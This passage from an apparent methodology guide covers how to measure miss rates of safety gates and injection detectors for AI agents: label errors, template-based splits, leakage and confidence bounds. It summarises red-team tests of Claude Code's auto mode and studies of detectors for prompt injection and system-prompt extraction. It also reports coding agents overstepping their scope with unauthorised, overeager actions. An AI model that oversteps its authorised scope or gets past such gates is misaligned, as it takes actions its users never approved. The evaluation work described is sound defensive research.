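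Such cases still count toward the end-to-end miss rate. To judge the classifier fairly, the evaluator can add a second label for whether the classifier's inputs were enough to show that the action was unauthorized. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has people label each action using exactly the information the guardrail receives. By that standard, at most 11 of the 143 actions would count as out of scope, which is too few for a useful miss rate.

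Stating the rules in the prompts from the start would make the labels clearer, but it also changes what the agent does. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from their prompts, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1%. With the rules stated, the three agents that Yang and colleagues tested proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs, so there were no such actions on which to measure a miss rate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording actions under vague requests and replaying them to the gate with the rules added, as Yang and colleagues did.

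### How wrong labels distort the miss rate

Suppose a test set has 200 cases labelled dangerous, but 10 of them are actually harmless. A perfect gate blocks the 190 dangerous actions and allows the 10 harmless ones, so its measured miss rate is 5%. A gate that blocks everything has a measured miss rate of zero. A good gate that misses 4 of the 190 dangerous actions and allows all 10 harmless ones has a true miss rate of 2.1%, but its measured rate is 7% (14 of 200), so an operator with a limit of 5% would reject it.

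Labelling dangerous actions as safe can hide the gate's misses. Suppose an evaluator labels 200,000 actions from real traffic and finds 200 dangerous ones, of which the gate missed 4. The miss rate appears to be 2%. If the labeller overlooked another 20 dangerous actions and the gate allowed 15 of them, the true rate is 19 in 220, or 8.6%. Those 20 labelling errors are only one per 10,000 actions. The overlooked actions are also likely to be subtle ones that the gate tends to allow.

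False alarms by the labeller are a problem in raw traffic too. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of harmless actions as dangerous, the 200,000 actions yield about 2,000 false cases alongside the 200 real ones. More than 90% of the "dangerous" set would then be harmless, so every case first marked as dangerous needs a second check.

### Double labelling and adjudication

Usually, at least two people label each case independently and then settle their disagreements. Jing and colleagues had three security experts label 200 contexts, and all three agreed on 186. Discussing the other 14 changed three of the majority labels. The researchers then wrote the permissions as formal rules and checked them with two separate programs. The programs reproduced 198 labels and left two undecided under a stricter reading of who could grant an approval.

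Raw agreement between labellers can look high when dangerous actions are rare. Two labellers who each mark 1% of actions as dangerous at random will agree on about 98% of all actions. Evaluators therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Jing and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.91, and Qu and colleagues reported 0.73 in a check of 50 samples.

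Many evaluators now use a language model as the first labeller. In AmPermBench, Claude Opus applied the benchmark's rule to each action, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But that calculation covers only the disputes found in the sample of 50. At the same rate, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed. If all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be very high, at 76%, and the main finding would hold.

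A program can label actions whose effects are observable. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a sandbox's state before and after each run, and check the changes against a hand-written list of what may change. Such comparisons can also reveal harm that a command's wording hides. In the migration case from *Shall We Approve?*, the command also dropped three tables, and the sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

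Labels for the type of harm need more checking than safe-or-unsafe labels. When reviewers audited the 1,000 agent records in *ATBench* (2026), they changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels, four of them from unsafe to safe. Among the records that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed or the resulting harm. An evaluator who reports misses by type or severity should check those labels separately.

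Rechecking only the gate's apparent errors introduces a new bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts, reports "de-noised" scores, calculated after correcting a benchmark's labels only where they disagreed with the classifier. Most of the classifier's false alarms remained errors after this review, but the procedure can only improve the score, because nobody corrects a wrong label that the classifier matched. A fairer method is to recheck every apparent miss and a random sample of the catches, with the gate's verdicts hidden from the reviewers, and then scale up the sample's results to all the catches.

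### Correcting for labels that remain wrong

If the evaluator knows how often the labels are wrong, arithmetic can remove part of the distortion. Let e be the share of "dangerous" labels that are wrong, and a the share of those mislabelled cases that the gate allows. Then

true miss rate = (measured miss rate − e·a) / (1 − e)

For the good gate above, this gives (7% − 5%) / 95%, or 2.1%. But e is usually an estimate. If the evaluator has 2,000 cases, rechecks 100 at random and finds 5 wrong labels, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 11%. The corrected miss rate could then be anything from about 5% to below zero. With so few rechecked cases, improving the labels is more useful than correcting the result.

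The Rogan-Gladen estimator, a related formula from epidemiology, can be used when an imperfect labeller marks a large set of actions. An evaluator could use it to estimate the false omission rate from a model's labels on allowed actions. The formula uses the labeller's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous actions it marks as dangerous, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless actions it marks as harmless.

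true dangerous share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity marks 1.2% of allowed actions as dangerous, the formula estimates a true rate of 0.22%. If the specificity is 98.8%, the estimate falls to zero. Correcting the rate of rare events therefore requires a more precise estimate of specificity than a small hand-labelled sample can provide.

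*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the estimate also becomes unstable as the labeller gets closer to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. Fiedler found that an alternative, PPI++, performs better. It starts from the dangerous share in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the model's labels differ between that sample and the full set.

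Reusing one hand-labelled sample for several systems is even riskier. In a test on biology questions, Fiedler compared two language models while correcting both scores with error rates measured on only one of them, and the corrected scores favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An evaluator comparing gates on different agents' actions should therefore hand-check a sample of the labeller's labels for each agent. Each sample should include actions that both the labeller and the gate labelled harmless, since two related models may miss the same danger.

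## Splitting the data by template so that the test is new to the classifier

If a classifier learns from labelled cases, the evaluator has to keep some of them back for the test, usually by choosing them at random. Random selection works badly when many cases come from a few templates, which are patterns that someone reused by changing names, paths or wording.

Suppose a team writes 12 command templates, six dangerous and six harmless, and fills in each one 50 ways. A random 80/20 split puts 480 of the 600 cases in training and 120 in the test. For each test case, the training set then includes about 39 cases from the same template. A lookup table with one verdict per template would get all 120 test cases right, but it could not classify a command from a thirteenth template. This is called leakage because the classifier learns about the test cases during training. Even with only five cases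 per template, a test case has at least one other case from its template in training 99.8% of the time.

A random split measures whether the classifier can handle new names in commands it saw in training. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, distinguished between handling new names and handling new queries in systems that turn English questions into database queries. The standard splits put each question in either the training set or the test set, but the same query could appear in both with different names. One of their datasets had 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries once placeholders replaced the names. They built a simple system that could only pick a query pattern from the training set and fill in the names, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. They proposed keeping all the questions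 for one query in the same set, and leading systems that had done very well on the old splits struggled on the new one.

### Making a group split

A group split does the same for any kind of family, so all cases from one template go to the same side. For an action gate, the procedure has five steps.

1. Give every case a template identifier. A program that generates cases can record the template as it goes. For other cases, the evaluator puts equivalent commands into one form (the same flags in a different order, for example) and replaces names, paths and numbers with placeholders, in the user's request as well as in the command. How much to mask is a choice. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks table and column names too, because otherwise queries with an identical structure can land on both sides. Heavier masking produces fewer, larger groups and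 a stricter test.

2. Merge near-duplicates. "Remove old branches" and "clean up stale branches" may have different identifiers but are really one template. If case A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one group. Deleting exact duplicates is not enough. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) pools the public training and test parts of one dataset and drops duplicate strings, which would leave any reworded siblings in place.

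3. Keep each dangerous case with its harmless twin. The branch deletion described earlier makes such a pair, because the same command is harmless after one request and dangerous after another. If the harmless twin is in training and the dangerous one in the test, a classifier that has memorized the command will allow it, and the miss rate will look worse than it would on new commands. Other splits of a pair can make the result look better. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives each pair of related attacks a shared identifier for this reason and checks that no identifier appears on both sides.

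4. Split by group while balancing the labels. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained classifiers to recognize harmful answers from language models. Sixteen models had answered each question, so a random split would have put answers to the same question on both sides. They assigned whole questions instead, using a standard routine that also keeps the share of harmful answers similar in each part. It also helps to cap the number of cases per template, so that one large family doesn't decide the result.

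5. Audit the split. After checking the identifiers, the evaluator should read some test cases next to their nearest neighbours in training, and then see how well a crude rule does. In an early version of the data in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the attacks were about 20 words long and the harmless documents about 120, so a classifier could score almost perfectly from length alone. A group split doesn't remove such a cue, because it is present in every template. The fix was to hide each attack in the middle of a document.

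### What each kind of split can support

An evaluator can hold out larger families than templates, and each choice supports a different claim.

| Held out of training | What a good test result supports |
|---|---|
| Fillings only (a random split) | The classifier handles known patterns with new names and paths |
| Templates | It handles new commands and phrasings for kinds of harm it has seen |
| Types of attack or harm | It handles some kinds of harm it has not seen |
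| Tools | It can judge actions from a tool that is new to it |
| Datasets | Its score does not depend on how one team wrote its cases |
| A later time period | It keeps working as agents, tasks and attacks change |

The rows can't be ranked by how new the test data is to the classifier, because next month's actions may come mostly from old templates, and two datasets may share many of their cases. An evaluator who holds out a dataset still has to look for near-duplicates in the others. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes how researchers later held out whole databases, which tests whether a system can work with tables it has never seen.

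The right split depends on where the gate will run. If an agent performs the same thirty maintenance jobs every night, a test that fills the training templates with new values may be close to real use. A general coding agent will propose commands that nobody on the evaluation team thought of, so its gate needs at least a template split, and preferably also a test on types of harm held out of training.

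### How much the split changes the result

Most of the direct comparisons come from detectors of malicious text, not from gates that judge actions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleanest in *The Model's Tell*. They studied attacks that try to make a language model reveal confidential text, such as its hidden instructions. They built cases by pairing confidential texts, which act as the fillings, with attack templates, and then held out 30% of the texts, 30% of the templates, or both.

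One detector measured how predictable the last 20 tokens (word pieces) of the input were to the model, which depends heavily on the attack's wording. The other added a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The table gives both detectors' AUC on two of the eleven models.

| Model and detector | Random split | New texts | New templates | Both new |
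|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, last 20 tokens | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, added sentence | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, last 20 tokens | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, added sentence | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.953 |

The first detector performed no worse on new fillings, but on new templates its performance fell to near chance on the Llama model. On the Gemma model, an evaluator who used only a random split would have picked the wrong detector.

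In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) held out whole types of attack to test a small language model trained to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. The detector's accuracy was 100% on a random split, where about 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Its accuracy was 75.5% on a second test set, which included three attack types absent from training. Labelling every prompt in that second set malicious would have been 66% accurate.

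The 25-point gap between the two test sets could reflect more than the new attack types, because the second set also used new documents and new attack sentences throughout. In repeat runs, the detector still caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but it missed 82% of the obfuscated attacks (text in base64 or spelled backwards, for example) and 12% of those split across variables. So nearly all of the increase in the miss rate came from the new types rather than the new wording. The new wording did cause false alarms on about a fifth of the ordinary instructions inside documents. The 75.5% figure also depends on the test mix, in which 60% of the attacks belonged to the held-out types.

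Akhi then added just 24 examples of the two main held-out types to the training data. On the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The detector also caught every attack built from templates that the 24 examples had not used, so it had not simply memorized those examples. It therefore passed the template split, but none of the harmless prompts in that test were encoded or split. On a further set that did include some, the detector caught 96% of the malicious encoded prompts but also wrongly flagged 91% of the harmless ones, up from 8% before the change. It had learned to treat encoded text as malicious. Only the harmless twins revealed this, which is a strong reason to build them for every held-out family.

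Holding out whole datasets is stricter in another way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in 18 public datasets.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation (five random parts, each used once as the test) | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Each dataset held out in turn | 0.912 |

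The official test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so they could not show how well the classifier would do on new sources. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Scores also fell on datasets with both kinds of prompt, so this shortcut does not explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some held-out datasets may contain unfamiliar attacks. Pooling scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ, may also lower the 0.912 a little.

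Results on individual datasets varied widely around the average. When each dataset was held out of training, the classifier caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections against tool-using agents, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A version built on a smaller language model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for every held-out dataset.

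The same effect appears in Akhi's study. A detector from the company deepset, trained on one part of deepset's public dataset, caught 98% of the injections in the other part and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 79% of Akhi's harmless prompts.

The evidence on action gates is thinner. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that checks an agent's planned tool calls using fixed rules and a small learned score. They generated 428 cases from nine templates and split them without keeping cases from the same template together. The gate's F1 was 0.949 on that test, 0.861 on an outside benchmark called R-Judge and 0.881 on a harder set that they wrote without reference to the rules. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the drop cannot all be attributed to leakage. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test parts (300, 63 and 128) also add up to 491, so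 either a figure is wrong or some of the 428 cases are in two parts.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) test a detector that reads the log of an agent's session and judges whether an injection took it over. No task template appeared in both training and test, and they ran the test only once, after all tuning. The detector's F1 was 0.983. A crude baseline with six features, such as the number of steps and of outside recipients, scored slightly higher on this split (0.678) than on the ordinary one (0.647). A group split therefore doesn't have to lower a score, especially for a model too simple to memorize templates. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also report a weakness that the split doesn't fix. A single language model wrote all the sessions, and a lookup based only on the fictional user and organization in each session reaches 86% accuracy. Ruling out this shortcut would require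 holding out organizations too, or testing on sessions from another source.

### Do the held-out families differ enough?

One detector's performance barely fell when its developers held out whole attack families. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present AdvGuard in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It monitors a user's queries for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They trained its main classifier on three attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

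The four families come from different research groups and use different methods, including paraphrasing, optimization and automated attackers, but they all have the same goal and send many similar queries. AdvGuard links similar queries into a graph and classifies the graph's shape, so the families may produce graphs with much the same shape. The paper's component tests support this, because on three sets of conversations, adding a simple statistical filter for unusually high similarity raised recall from 69% to 100% before the learned classifier was applied. If a simple statistic catches every family, holding one out is an easy test.

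The harmless prompts were an even easier test because Nayan and colleagues split them at random. We therefore cannot infer from the zero false alarms how the classifier would treat new kinds of harmless work. In a separate test, AdvGuard's recall was about 94% on both jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections, and it flagged 10% and 4% of the harmless queries, respectively.

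The 99.98% is good evidence that the classifier will recognize another automated prompt-extraction tool that also repeats itself. It is weak evidence about attackers who vary their queries, and no evidence about other kinds of attack. For action gates, deleting storage at three cloud providers may count as three families by name, but a classifier that has learned two of them will probably recognize the third. Deleting storage, revoking a colleague's access and switching off logs differ more from one another. Before relying on a held-out result, an evaluator can fit a very simple rule to the training families and test it on the held-out family. If the simple rule also succeeds, the families are too similar to support a broad claim.

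### Leakage without training

Many gates are general language models with a written prompt and no training set of their own, but test cases can still leak into the prompt. If an engineer reads the misses, adds a rule for each and runs the same cases again, the new miss rate mostly measures how well the rules fit those cases. Examples in the prompt are also training data, so all cases built from their templates belong in the training split.

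Choosing the prompt with the best test results has a similar effect, even if nobody reads the cases. The wording matters a great deal. Fomin tried four prompts for the same judge model, and they caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 dangerous actions, and every prompt has a true miss rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show only about 5 misses on average, instead of 10. In practice prompts share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but the chosen prompt's measured miss rate will still be too low on average.

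The remedy is to write and choose prompts using one group of templates, then test the final version once on another. Jeon and colleagues followed this rule with two outside benchmarks, which they did not use until they had finished selecting models. The same rule applies to rules and thresholds, and a threshold also needs its own calibration set. Once a team has used the test misses to improve the gate, that test set becomes development data, and the next test needs new cases.

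Pretraining contamination is harder to control. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a public benchmark, its answers or discussions of it, and the evaluator's split cannot remove that exposure. Published detectors pose the same problem. One from the company Protect AI scored 93.6% on Akhi's test with held-out types, far above Akhi's own detector, and caught every obfuscated attack. Akhi attributes this to broader training data. The "held-out" types were new to only one of the two detectors, so the comparison doesn't show which generalizes better.

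When a model's training data is secret, the best protection is a private test set built from templates that have never been public and, ideally, were written after the model's training cutoff. An evaluator can also rewrite a public benchmark with new templates that keep the same dangers and permissions. If the new cases are no harder than the old ones, a sharp rise in the miss rate suggests that the model had recognized the old ones.

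### Apollo's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research ran a held-out test of Claude Code's auto mode, whose gate runs on a prompted language model. In the red-team exercise described earlier, Apollo inserted its attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

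On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to these attacks, so this is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence, because it covers the shared and held-out sets together and so includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes. Anthropic did not publish a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If the old version had also missed 12% of that set, the two changes would bring the rate to about 8%, but the starting rate could have been different.

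The same team wrote both sets during the same project, and Anthropic does not report whether the sets shared templates or methods. The retest therefore supports a claim only about new attacks from Apollo. Attacks from a team that uses different methods might give a different result.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that it had not shared with Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards. That left the gate almost nothing to catch, so the test provided little evidence of how well the gate works, even though the scenarios were new to it.

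### The cost of having few templates

A group split can leave few templates in the test set. In the example with 12 templates, a fifth of the data is two or three templates, and perhaps only one of them is dangerous. The result then depends heavily on which templates are held out. Suppose instead that all 12 templates are dangerous, and that the classifier would fail on three of them if they were new to it. A split that holds out two templates at random will include none of those three 55% of the time, and the classifier will then appear to have no weakness. The 100 test cases don't help much because they contain only two patterns, so a valid upper bound on the miss rate is still high.

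The evaluator can test on every template by rotating the split. With 12 templates, that means training 12 classifiers, each without one template, and testing each on the template it has not seen. The report can then list the misses for each template. This takes little compute for a small classifier but may take too much for a large one. The results also come from 12 slightly different classifiers, and they measure the version that goes into use only indirectly, because that version normally trains on all 12 templates. Rotation is harder still for a prompted gate. An engineer who has read all the templates cannot forget one of them, so someone else has to write the held-out cases.

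Writing more templates usually helps more than adding fillings. A set of 120 templates with five fillings each has the same 600 cases as 12 templates with 50 each, but holding out a fifth of the templates gives 24 new patterns to test instead of two or three. More templates also help training. In Akhi's experiments, cutting the training data to a quarter left accuracy on the held-out test about the same (76.2% against 75.5%), while adding 24 examples of the missing attack types made a very large difference.

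## Putting an upper bound on the miss rate

A gate that blocks all 50 dangerous actions in a test has a measured miss rate of zero. Its true miss rate, the share it would allow from an unlimited supply of similar actions, could still be several percent. The upper confidence bound is the largest true miss rate compatible with the result.

To find it, ask which miss rates would make a result this good unlikely. If the true rate were 10%, the gate would catch all 50 cases with probability 0.9^50, or 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 2%, the probability would be 36%, so a clean result can't rule it out. At 95% confidence, the evaluator rules out every rate at which a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. With no misses in n independent cases, the highest surviving rate m solves (1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives

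upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases, this is 5.8%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that an evaluator can replace the 0.05 to get a different confidence level. The 3 becomes about 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

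A short record with no failures can't rule out a high failure rate. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a gate that lets an agent perform a class of action unattended once its record is good enough. They calculate that ten clean approvals, a common requirement, can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

### When the gate misses some cases

If a classifier misses k of n dangerous cases, the upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, or the exact binomial bound. It has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute it as BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). The table shows how many dangerous cases a test needs to support a given bound.

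| Upper bound at 95% confidence | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for accepting or rejecting control software based on a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. The tolerated failure rate is the risk the operator accepts, while the confidence level controls the chance of being misled by a lucky test. A system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate, not the measured rate, is within the tolerated rate.

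A 95% confidence level means that if many evaluators tested gates this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true miss rate. The probability that a particular gate's miss rate is below its bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low miss rates were before the test.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and are drawn from the kind of dangerous actions the claim covers. Fifty commands from one template carry much less information than fifty unrelated ones.

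### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for auto mode, which corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 real overeager actions. The two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.2% to 30.3% and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. An operator who only worries that the miss rate is too high can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives a one-sided upper bound of about 28.3%.

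Using the upper bound changes the earlier choice between stage 1 alone and both stages together. Both stages together had a miss rate of 17%, which met a limit of 20%, but they don't qualify if the operator requires the upper bound to be below 20%. With the same share of misses, the test would need roughly 500 overeager actions to bring the upper bound below that limit. Stage 1 alone had a miss rate of 6.6%, which met a limit of 10%, but its upper bound is about 14% if it missed three actions and 17% if it missed four.

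The n in these formulas counts only dangerous cases. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary tool calls don't help estimate the miss rate, although they do give a precise estimate of the false-block rate (about 40 in 10,000 gives an interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.54%). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) makes the same point about text classifiers. If 300 of 2,000 labelled texts are positive, the sample size for recall is 300. A report that gives only "10,052 actions tested" therefore omits the number of dangerous cases, which is needed to bound the miss rate.

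Auto mode's larger tests have tighter bounds. If all the cases were independent, the 57 misses in 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts give an upper bound of about 7.1%, and the 116 misses in 1,053 staged commands from Anthropic's August experiment give about 12.7%. Neither bound applies to real overeager actions, since a confidence bound covers only sampling error within one source of cases. Anthropic published miss rates of 12% and 7% for the Apollo red-team exercise but not the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate a bound.

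### Why the choice of formula matters

Many reports use the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. Its upper bound is the measured rate plus a multiple of the estimated standard error, √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). With no misses, the measured rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

Several other methods avoid this. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the measured rate. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which describes how plausible each miss rate was before the test, and update it with the result. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The table compares one-sided 95% upper bounds.

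| Method | 0 of 100 missed | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 9 of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 4.66% | 7.57% | 28.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.92% | 4.61% | 7.50% | 27.8% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 4.36% | 7.27% | 27.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 3.84% | 6.87% | 27.2% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 2.64% | 5.81% | 25.9% |

With 9 misses out of 52, all the methods except the normal approximation give nearly the same upper bound. The methods differ most when there are few misses, as there should be with a good gate.

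In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals fail in small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true scores and checked how often each interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. That average probably understates the problem for gates, because the simulated scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the approximation is worst near the ends. Anglin's simulations included more high scores. With fewer than 50 cases and high true recall, the normal interval often contained the true recall less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

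A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The normal interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of tests have exactly one miss, and for those tests the interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 cases but stops just short of it with 592.

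The basic bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test cases, also gives an upper bound of zero when the classifier catches all 100 cases, because every resample contains only catches. Anglin addresses this by adding one artificial catch and one artificial miss before resampling. This adjustment is mainly useful for F1, which is not a simple proportion and so has no Clopper-Pearson or Wilson interval.

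There is disagreement about which method should replace the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Brown and colleagues don't recommend Clopper-Pearson either, and prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. Both groups judge two-sided intervals mainly by whether they contain the true value about 95% of the time on average. Someone setting a safety limit instead needs to know the chance that the upper bound falls below the true miss rate, and Brown and colleagues note that one-sided intervals behave differently from two-sided ones.

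In a test with 100 cases, a gate with a true miss rate of 2% has no misses 13% of the time. The Jeffreys upper bound is then 1.90%, which is below the true rate, so the bound fails more than twice as often as the allowed 5%. The Wilson bound can also fail more than 5% of the time, but by a smaller margin. If the true rate is 2.7%, it fails in about 6.5% of tests. The Clopper-Pearson bound never fails more than 5% of the time, whatever the true rate.

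That guarantee requires some extra cases. To support an upper limit of 1% with no misses, an evaluator needs 299 cases with Clopper-Pearson, 268 with Wilson and 191 with Jeffreys. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for the increase in sample size. Needing 31 more cases than Wilson is a small drawback when the bound decides whether an agent may access a production database, so Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for pass-or-fail decisions. Wilson is fine for error bars in a chart or for informal comparisons. The normal approximation is adequate only when there are many misses and many catches, and even then it has little advantage because software computes the others just as easily.

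Bayesian bounds are suitable when the people relying on the result accept the prior. The choice of prior matters most when the test finds no misses. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to be neutral, but after 100 cases with no misses, the uniform prior gives a bound of 2.92% and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.90%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and argue for basing the prior on existing knowledge instead. For a gate, that could be the miss rates of earlier versions. But a vendor and its customer may not agree on how well an earlier version's miss rate predicts the new one's, so a report that uses such a prior should also give the Clopper-Pearson bound.

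### Planning the number of cases

The smallest plan that supports a 5% limit on the miss rate uses 59 cases and allows no misses, but a good gate will often fail it. The next table gives the chance of passing under three plans that all support this limit.

| Plan | True miss rate 1% | True miss rate 2% | True miss rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 cases, no misses allowed | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 93 cases, at most 1 miss | 76% | 44% | 5% |
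| 181 cases, at most 4 misses | 96% | 70% | 5% |

A gate with a true miss rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, fails the 59-case test almost half the time but nearly always passes with 181 cases. The test size should therefore be based on both the highest miss rate the operator will tolerate and the rate the developers expect. The closer the expected rate is to the limit, the larger the test has to be. If the two are equal, the gate will pass only about 5% of the time, whatever the test size.

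An evaluator who wants to estimate the miss rate, rather than test whether it is below a limit, can choose a sample size based on the desired width of the confidence interval. Using a simplified version of the Wilson interval, Anglin calculates that a 95% interval of ±5 percentage points requires 145 positive cases if the true recall is 90%. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points requires 562, nearly four times as many.

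### Separate bounds for each kind of danger

Suppose a gate catches all 300 dangerous actions in a test, with 50 cases from each of six categories, such as deleting data, exposing secrets and switching off logs. The upper bound on the miss rate is 1.0% overall, but 5.8% for each category. The overall bound applies only if the six categories are equally common in real use. If nearly all real dangerous actions are deletions, the relevant bound is close to 5.8%.

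If six separate bounds each have a 5% chance of being too low, and the chances are independent, at least one bound will be too low 26% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of categories, leaving 0.83% for each. The upper bound on a category's miss rate after 50 cases without a miss then rises from 5.8% to 9.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% in every category at once, the evaluator needs 94 cases without a miss in each category instead of 59.

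The correction is unnecessary if the gate goes into use only when every category meets its limit. A bad gate would be approved only if the category that exceeds its limit passed its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other categories there are. The correction is needed if the operator will switch on automatic approval for whichever categories pass, because each extra category is another chance to approve something unsafe. It is also needed if a report picks out the category with the best result.

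The same calculation applies when the groups have different limits. An operator might tolerate a miss rate of 1% for catastrophic actions and 20% for the rest. If the classifier must meet both limits to be approved, it needs to be tested on 299 catastrophic cases and 14 others without a miss. If it can be approved for either group alone, the numbers rise to 368 and 17.

Another option is to fix the order of the categories in advance, test each at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. The categories before that failure pass. No correction for multiple tests is needed because the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of getting past the first unsafe category. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) cite this principle in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* when choosing a threshold for a gate that selects between two models. However, their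 procedure continues past failing thresholds until one passes, which the principle does not permit.

### Stopping early

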